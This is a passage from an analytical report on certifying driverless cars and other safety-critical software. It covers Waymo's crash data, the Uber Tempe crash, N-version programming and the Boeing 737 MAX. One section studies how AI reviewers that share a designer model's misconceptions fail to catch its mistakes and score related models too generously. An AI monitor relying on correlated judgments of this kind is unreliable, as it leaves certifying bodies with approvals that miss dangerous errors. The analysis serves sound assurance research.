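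An assessor's main technical task is thus to audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis and decide whether it covers the reasonably foreseeable conditions. This requires understanding roads, weather and people, as well as the test tools, since Sidley reports that simulation tools must be "credible and understood". It does not require explaining how the neural networks reach their answers. The world motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in June but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

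The United States does not require government approval before any car is sold. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate them and seek recalls afterwards. As of May 2026, the country had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving. NHTSA invited public comment on the draft global rules in January, and a paper it submitted to the UN working group in October lists a safety case among potential chapters, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from the United States, where no national authority has certified them.

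### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo vehicles per million miles | Human-driven vehicles per million miles | Difference |
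|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires and human drivers' crashes from police records, leaving out freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, it weights the human figures to match where its cars drive. It publishes the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

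Police get no report of about 32 percent of crashes that injure someone, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the figures for airbags and serious injuries this way, and those reductions are as large or larger.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, did their own analysis of crash reports. They excluded bumps too minor for a person to report to the police and counted 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Their conclusion is in the title, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

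The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that the taxis sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to hurt, and that their mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Waymo's answers appear on its own site and in The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Waymo counts injuries to anyone involved, including people in other vehicles, and its airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. Waymo is also right that the certainty of a comparison depends on the number of crashes, not on the share of national driving. With more than 1,000 injury crashes expected at the human rate and fewer than 200 observed, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

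Waymo agrees that its mileage is still too small to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles.

The record is also limited as evidence for an assessor because the human benchmark covers everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, while the UN rules ask for a match with a competent and careful driver. Waymo says it uses a stricter comparison, with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, when it tests collision avoidance before release. It lacks the mileage data to do the same for crash rates.

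The total also pools every version of the software that has driven without a human since the service began. Waymo sensibly explains that smaller samples would make the comparison less certain, but Strigini's caution about systems that change still applies. Waymo itself uses the crash record as a check after the fact and relies on its safety case to decide whether a release is ready.

Waymo has driven too few miles to measure its death rate reliably, so it has also tested its system on crash scenarios. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the system in place of each driver. The system avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system does not make the mistakes that kill people now. The simulations cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine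 would make, because every scenario comes from a crash that a human driver caused.

### Tempe, 2018

Late on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A test operator sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary, but was looking at a phone. According to a 2019 reconstruction by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its sensors first detected her.

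| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Along the road, not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
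| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system then waited one second before acting. Uber had added the delay to reduce sudden braking for false alarms, and expected the operator to step in. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 miles per hour. With the braking assumed in the pedestrian example, a car travelling at 44 miles per hour needs about 37 metres to stop and covers about 39 metres in two seconds. The Uber car could therefore have stopped if it had recognised the danger two seconds before impact, when it had already been detecting her for more than three seconds.

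Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her movement. It therefore kept treating her as an object that had just appeared, although its sensors had recorded her moving steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor assessment of risk among the contributing factors.

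Under ISO 21448, this was a hazard that arose without any malfunction. The system's unstable labels were a performance limit, and its lack of any provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk was an incomplete requirement. A woman pushing a bicycle across the road triggered both.

Preventing the crash did not require understanding the perception software's learned parts. The rule that discarded her track and the one-second delay were both ordinary programming. A reviewer could have found the flaw by reading the design and asking what happens to an object's history when its label changes. The reviewer would also have needed to know that labels change from moment to moment, which ordinary test drives would show.

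A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road at night would probably have exposed the problem too, and the scenario is not unusual. But testers tend to share the designers' assumptions. If the designers expected pedestrians only at crosswalks, the testers may have looked for them only there. Once the crash had made the scenario known, it was easy to replay. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact.

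### Stopped school buses

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. US drivers must normally wait for such a bus because children may be crossing. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall, number 25E084, over a software defect that could cause its cars to drive around these buses. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing, Waymo told NHTSA that every affected vehicle had received the corrected software by 17 November.

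On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened afterwards. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no citation for passing a school bus since March.

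The incidents after Waymo's update show that the fix was incomplete, but their timing doesn't show how much it helped. NHTSA had been investigating for only about a month when Waymo finished the update, so nearly all of the period it was watching came after the fix, and the fleet was growing. The rate of incidents per mile may still have dropped sharply.

Unlike the case of the woman in Tempe, a stopped school bus belongs on any list of test scenarios for American streets. The gap was somewhere within the scenario. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could make a car slow or stop for the bus and then pass it. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed this. Waymo has not made public how it tested this case, but longer tests, with the bus stationary for a minute and traffic moving around it, would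 have been an easy way to check for the defect.

According to The Machine Record, an online case registry, the recall filing reported no collisions, so none of these events would have appeared in the crash statistics used to compare the fleet with human drivers. A fleet can have an excellent injury record while it repeats an act that will eventually kill a child. Regulators who rely on behavioural evidence after release therefore need reports of traffic violations as well as crashes. In this case, schools supplied much of that evidence, not the operator.

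Understanding why a car sets off again might have mattered more for fixing the defect than for finding it, because engineers who don't know the cause would struggle to show that they had removed it. NHTSA's inquiry is meant to establish what caused the later incidents, which may show whether the original defect survived the update or a different one produced the same behaviour.

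## Whether separately built versions fail separately

Engineers who cannot show that a program is correct can instead have it written more than once. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles and L. Chen proposed this method, called N-version programming, in the late 1970s. Separate teams write programs from the same specification without talking to one another. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a simple voting program outputs the majority answer.

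The idea of running several versions comes from hardware, where engineers fit three copies of a part because parts rarely wear out at the same time. Three copies of one program would all make the same mistake on the same input, so the versions have to differ. This approach does not require anyone to understand how any version works.

The arithmetic is attractive. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two fail together is about

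3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

An assessor could confirm the figure for each version with 3,000 failure-free tests, but would need a million to confirm three in a million for the whole system directly. N-version programming would thus get around the limits of testing for extreme reliability. Avizienis wrote in 1984 that combining versions that had not been separately verified might "decrease cost while increasing reliability", and someone else suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

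All of this depends on the versions failing independently, which Avizienis himself called a conjecture.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote the same program, which decided from up to 100 radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The program checked 15 conditions, mostly geometric, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 true-or-false results.

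Each student received the specification and 15 worked examples and was told not to discuss the project. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of the 241 results differed from a reference program's result. The reference program had run several million cases in earlier work.

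Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. At least four programs failed together on 361 cases, and eight failed together on two.

Some of the students made the same mistakes in reasoning. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons agree in exact arithmetic, but the program had to compare numbers to limited precision, so borderline cases came out differently. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and other students forgot to check for one of these angles. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and every shared fault appeared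 at both universities.

Programs also failed together when their mistakes were different. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced this to special-case inputs that cause trouble at several steps of the calculation. Two programs can have mistakes at different steps and still fail on the same unusual arrangement of input points.

### The dispute with UCLA

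Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They considered it a small classroom exercise with no disciplined development process, and thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. In their later experiment, six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages under stricter rules. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

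In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on 0.07 percent of cases on average, compared with 27 percent in an earlier UCLA experiment. They conceded that this comparison might be unfair, because the UCLA test cases may have been chosen for difficulty. They said the 200 tests were only a screen for programs the students had already tested themselves.

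Their best reply was that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but published no figures on versions failing on the same input. A voting system goes wrong when that happens, whether or not the faults are identical. The group's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, so the versions had less room to differ. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, used a process closer to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent.

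Knight and Leveson were right that separately built versions do not fail independently, but their critics had a point that the development process affects how many faults the versions share. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) compared nine such experiments and found fewer shared faults in those with tighter rules for writing the specification and answering teams' questions. After a first round of acceptance tests in one of the last experiments, which built a flight controller, groups of three versions failed about 13 times less often than single versions. In the NASA experiment, they failed only about four times less often.

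Bishop also suspected that the interceptor problem was close to a worst case, because it combines many conditions with "or". A wrong value that feeds an "or" changes the result only when all the other values are false. The other values are false on the same inputs in every version, so unrelated errors become visible together.

Even with a better development process, separately built versions can share errors that come from their specification. In one experiment with reactor shutdown software, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. At Warsaw, three versions that correctly implemented the specified spoiler logic would all have kept the spoilers shut.

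Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts. They did not say that multiple versions are useless, though people often attribute a broader conclusion to them than the one they drew. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that the possible groups of three programs from the experiment were on average about ten times more reliable than the single programs. But some single programs were more reliable than some groups of three, and an assessor has to judge a particular system rather than the average.

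### Why teams that never talk fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this should be expected. They imagine all the programs that qualified teams might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input, θ, is the share of those programs that get it wrong. Picking a team is then like drawing a program at random from the pool, and separate teams correspond to separate draws. The inputs also arrive at random, so

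P(one version fails) = mean of θ

P(two versions both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of the mean difficulty. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is hardly ever true of a real problem.

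For example, suppose 99 percent of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and each version fails 10 percent of the time on the remaining 1 percent.

1. One version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs, or one in 1,000.
2. Independence predicts that two versions fail together on 0.001 × 0.001 of inputs, or one in a million.
3. In fact both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in 10,000.

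The two versions fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts, although neither team influenced the other. Each version fails only on hard inputs, so if one has failed, the other's chance of failing on the same input is one in ten instead of one in 1,000.

Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee used a hypothetical spread of difficulty across inputs that they considered plausible, with an average failure probability of two in 10,000 per version. Under their model, a system would need 17 versions to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. Adding versions can also make failure more likely. If 60 percent of all possible programs fail on an input, a single version has a 60 percent chance of failing on it, a majority vote among three has about a 65 percent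 chance, and the chance approaches certainty as more versions are added.

An assessor can confirm by audit that the teams never communicated, but not that their programs will fail separately. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands might both fail on the same demand once in a million, or almost once in 1,000. Littlewood, Strigini and Popov conclude that the dependence between the versions' failures has to be measured. That means testing the combined system, which brings back the test times that multiplying the failure rates was meant to avoid.

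### Forcing the versions to differ

The model assumes that every team draws from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), let managers give each team a different method, such as another programming language or another way of testing. Inputs that are hard for people using method A may then be easier for people using method B, and

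P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, if a different 1 percent of inputs were hard for B, the two versions would never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of the hard inputs were the same, joint failure would be 50 times as likely as independence predicts.

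Nobody can measure the covariance for a new project, since that would take many programs written by each method. Littlewood and Miller treated the universities as two methods and found a positive correlation for the interceptor programs. Forcing diversity can also backfire if method B is worse than method A, because two versions from A might then be more reliable together than one from each.

Airbus used more than one version of the software in the flight-control computers of the A320, A330 and A340. The computers work in pairs, with one monitoring the other. If their results differ by more than a set amount, the pair shuts itself down and other pairs take over. According to Littlewood and colleagues, this diversity added confidence, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Aviation guidance at the time allowed applicants to substitute diversity for some standard assurance work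 if they demonstrated its benefit.

For the 777, Boeing used different types of processor instead of separately written versions of the software. Keeping the teams separate would have meant restricting conversation between its software engineers and its system engineers, and Boeing saw that conversation as an important defence against wrong requirements. If Rushby is right that nearly all flight software failures come from requirements, Boeing gave up protection against a rarer kind of mistake to keep that defence.

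Airbus's pairs need less from diversity than a vote does, because a pair only has to disagree when something is wrong, while a vote needs a correct majority. Bishop calculates that if each version has an even chance of containing no faults, a group of three has a 50 percent chance of a faultless majority, while a pair has a 75 percent chance that at least one member is faultless. Swedish State Railways used two programs in the same way, and the signals turned red if the results differed. A pair works only when there is a safe state or another computer to fall back on, and it cannot detect an error if both programs make the same mistake.

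### The interceptor experiment with AI programmers

N-version programming remained rare partly because it multiplies the cost of writing the software. AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, have removed most of that cost. Developers can now have models from different companies write dozens of versions of a program.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment. They gave the original specification to 23 models, run through five agent systems, and asked each for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

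| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 27 students | 23 AI models, three languages each |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | about 115 |

The most common mistake was again geometric. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. These circles are the same only when the triangle has no angle greater than 90°. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. Other failures came from an ambiguity in how the specification defines an angle.

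Changing the language or the agent did little to reduce shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. This is expected if the mistake is in the mathematics, because translating a wrong formula from Pascal into Rust does not correct it.

Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 cases in a million, while the 17,296 groups of three failed on an average of 131. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is worthwhile.

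The averages combine two different effects. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, but the other two programs in any group outvoted it unless they were wrong as well. Voting did much less about the shared mistake. The published totals imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so the 5,406 groups (31 percent) that included at least two of those programs would fail on all 419. Almost all the failures that remained after voting came from these groups. An assessor who received one of them would see at least two of its three programs agree on the wrong answer, even if the programs came from three companies and were written in three languages.

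OpenAI's Codex was the only agent whose accepted programs never failed, so a developer who happened to choose it would have gained nothing by voting. The same pattern appears in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, a larger study by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026). They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and calculated how much voting would improve on single programs if failures were independent. Groups of three achieved 43 percent of that improvement, and groups of five 44 percent. The share of problems solved without any error rose from 88 percent for single programs to 91 percent for groups of five.

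Mixing models made the most difference. When all three programs came from one model, voting achieved only 27 percent of the possible gain. Varying the instructions, including asking for unconventional solutions, had almost no effect. The best pair of models was right 97 percent of the time, slightly less than the 98 percent that the stronger model achieved alone.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, although most of them had taken the same shortcut, using the overall size of a grid instead of the positions of the values in it. Counting overlapping test failures can therefore understate how much two programs have in common.

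Both studies used small, self-contained problems, and the models in the larger study were much weaker than the strongest available. Better models may make fewer mistakes of every kind. That would make voting less necessary, but it would not show that the remaining mistakes are independent.

### When one AI system checks another's design

Diversity also matters when an AI system produces a design that no expert can follow and the applicant offers a second AI system's approval as evidence. The value of that approval depends on whether the second system would notice the first one's mistakes, just as the value of a second safety argument depends on which assumptions it shares with the first.

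*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

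More recent measurements show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

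Some of this agreement comes from the questions themselves. If one wrong option is especially plausible, models with nothing in common will still choose it, which is the Eckhardt-Lee effect again. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with a baseline that accounts for how often other models give the same wrong answer to each question. An assessor can use that comparison to choose a reviewer, but a reviewer that makes the same mistake will miss it, whatever the reason for the agreement.

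Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that stronger models' programs overlapped less with those of other models. The tasks differ, since a program can be wrong in countless ways and a multiple-choice answer in only a few. Nobody has shown which result applies to reviewing engineering designs.

Shared errors also distort the reviewer's marks. Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers without a human answer key. It scored less accurate models too high because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The inflation was greatest for models from its own company or family. It also scored models more accurate than itself too low, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

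In a hypothetical certification process, one AI system produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 contain a dangerous mistake, and a second AI system reviews them, normally missing one mistake in ten. If the two systems' weaknesses are unrelated, 10 dangerous designs get through. If the reviewer shares the misconception behind 30 of the mistakes, it approves all 30 and misses 7 of the other 70, so 37 get through. The reviewer could still catch nine in ten in a trial where people chose which mistakes to plant, so the planted mistakes should include some that the designing system has actually made.

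Reviewing a design differs from answering exam questions. Unlike a voter, a reviewer can run simulations, look for counterexamples and try to write a machine-checked proof. These advantages shrink if the same AI system, or a closely related one, also wrote the specification and the tests.

Disagreement between systems is more useful to an assessor than agreement. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, though voting often failed to select the correct answer. Engineers have long tested systems by looking for disagreements between them, as the Utah researchers did with C compilers, because they do not have to work out the right answers in advance. Bishop reports that when researchers repeated a reactor-software experiment in this way, they found 31 of 33 known faults. The method misses faults that make every version wrong in the same way, so someone still has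 to check a sample of the cases where all the versions agree.

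## The Boeing 737 MAX and whether assessors understood what they approved

Human reviewers, like AI ones, can miss a mistake because they share the designer's assumptions or see only part of the design. Both happened when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 under the aviation regime described earlier, which is meant to make people follow a design from the whole aircraft down to the line of code. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

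Several inquiries examined how the FAA came to approve that software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, followed an 18-month investigation that drew on some 600,000 pages of records. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audited the FAA's role.

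### What MCAS did

The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), controlled the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, which can tilt to push the nose up or down. Pilots normally tilt it with a switch on the control column to "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column. For quick changes they move the column itself, which works smaller hinged surfaces called elevators.

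Boeing needed MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher. When the wing met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), the engine housings produced extra lift that tended to raise the nose. In a tight turn at high speed, this made the control column too easy to pull back. US rules require the pulling force to increase as the aircraft nears a stall, when the wing loses its lift. MCAS tilted the stabilizer slightly nose-down to make the column feel heavier. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that the aircraft might not have met the rules without such a function.

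During the flight-test programme Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the heads of the MAX programme approved a stronger version of MCAS for that case. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the stabilizer had to move further. A low-speed stall can also happen in nearly level flight, without the strong g-forces of a tight turn, so Boeing stopped requiring those forces before MCAS could activate.

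| | First version | Version on the aircraft that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| When it was meant to act | Tight turns at high speed | Also near a stall at low speed |
| What set it off | High angle of attack and strong g-forces | High angle of attack |
| Largest stabilizer movement per activation | About 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that vane read too high, the flight computer responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and tilted the stabilizer for about nine seconds. A pilot could reverse the movement with the trim switch, but MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times. The bad reading also set off stall, airspeed and altitude warnings, which made it harder for the crew to work out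 what was wrong.

As with the spoilers at Warsaw, the software correctly implemented its requirement, but that requirement was unsafe in circumstances its writers had not properly considered.

### The hazard ratings

In Boeing's hazard assessment, losing MCAS was a minor failure. That was reasonable, since the Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no unsafe behaviour in simulated high-speed turns without it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation "major" in ordinary flight and "hazardous" in more extreme manoeuvres. In aviation's scheme a hazardous failure must be rarer than about one in ten million flight hours. Boeing reached that figure by multiplying two probabilities:

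10⁻³ (the aircraft is in that part of its flight range) × 10⁻⁴ (the function fails, per hour) = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Multiplying by 10⁻³ allowed the function itself to fail a thousand times more often than the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this figure came from FAA guidance for choosing flight tests, and that using it in a safety calculation was not standard practice.

The hazard rating mattered more than the calculations. If Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed a single failure to cause it, and MCAS would have needed at least a second sensor. The lower rating depended on the assumption that a trained crew would notice the stabilizer moving and correct it at once. Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim each time.

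### Four seconds

FAA guidance for test flights allowed a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing used the same four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the whole 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the four-second assumption. The three-second part dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found response times much longer than the guidance assumed, even for events the pilots expected.

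In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that four Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew of this result, but found no sign that any of them had told the agency. The committee acknowledges that the rules did not require Boeing to report it.

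Some commentators blamed the airlines and their crews, with some justification. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished vane to the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash. On its next flight MCAS activated wrongly, and the crew recovered after a third pilot riding in the cockpit told them to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. The episode shows that pilots could save the aircraft, but this crew needed help from a third pilot with no other duties. Boeing's safety argument depended on an ordinary crew of two succeeding nearly every time.

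### Who knew what

Revision C of Boeing's requirements for MCAS covered only the high-speed version, revision D added low speed, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no safety analysis of any revision after C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to analyse the low-speed addition, which activated in both crashes.

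A separate whole-aircraft analysis of combined failures might have revealed the problem. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst combination, in which one vane stops working and the other gives false readings. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not raise its rating, and nobody reopened the analysis. The crashes came from a single vane giving a false reading, a milder event that the analysis had never covered separately. Boeing kept the analysis internal, although European regulators had recommended making it part of the certification evidence.

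The MAX was legally a change to an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, which governs such approvals, the applicant assesses what it has changed and whatever those changes affect. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack vanes, and MCAS did not affect them. MCAS depended on them, but the rule did not require applicants to assess what a change depends on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding that requirement.

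Under the rule, many of Boeing's submissions were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, but the assumptions behind the assessment stayed in Boeing's internal files. The summary arrived too late for the agency to influence the design, and Boeing never updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed version of MCAS.

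Boeing had briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but the briefings went to separate groups. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the agency had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so could not assess Boeing's work on it independently. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Some FAA engineers first received a full account of the system in January 2019, nearly two years after the agency had certified the aircraft.

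Pilots knew even less about MCAS. Hours after the programme's leaders approved the stronger version in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the crew's operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

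### Work delegated to Boeing's staff

Boeing employees did much of the checking. Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, and the FAA had authorised a unit within Boeing to make findings on the FAA's behalf, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization.

That unit had about 1,500 staff. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing airliner programme. The FAA at first delegated the acceptance of about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans. It delegated more as the project went on, including the system safety documents for MCAS, which it had first kept.

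Boeing's own engineers noticed weaknesses, as supporters of delegation would expect. In 2015 a Boeing representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activations. Both went to colleagues inside Boeing, but neither led to an adequate change in the design, and the FAA did not hear about the 2016 concerns.

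Boeing's procedures made it harder to pass such doubts on. A representative with a question had to try to settle it within the unit before raising it with the FAA, and had to send the unit a summary of any direct conversation with the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

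The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that the extent of delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the authority stays engaged. The team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Delegates know a design more closely than the authority does, but this helps the authority only if they can report problems to it.

### What kind of failure it was

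Experts could easily have understood MCAS, whose logic fits in a paragraph. A competent engineer who was told that it relied on a single angle-of-attack vane, could activate repeatedly and could move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees each time could have asked what would happen if the vane gave a wrong reading. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a formal paper on this unusual use of the stabilizer. Writing it would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators, leaving the pilots unable to hold the nose up with the column.

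The crew was the hard part of the system to understand. The review team distinguished the aircraft alone, which might be merely complicated, from the aircraft with its pilots, in which a small cause can have a very large effect. An engineer who knew every line of the MCAS code could still have been wrong to assume that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, and the FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines.

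Strong evidence shows that Boeing withheld information. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show employees planning to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, specifically the group that sets pilot training. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022.

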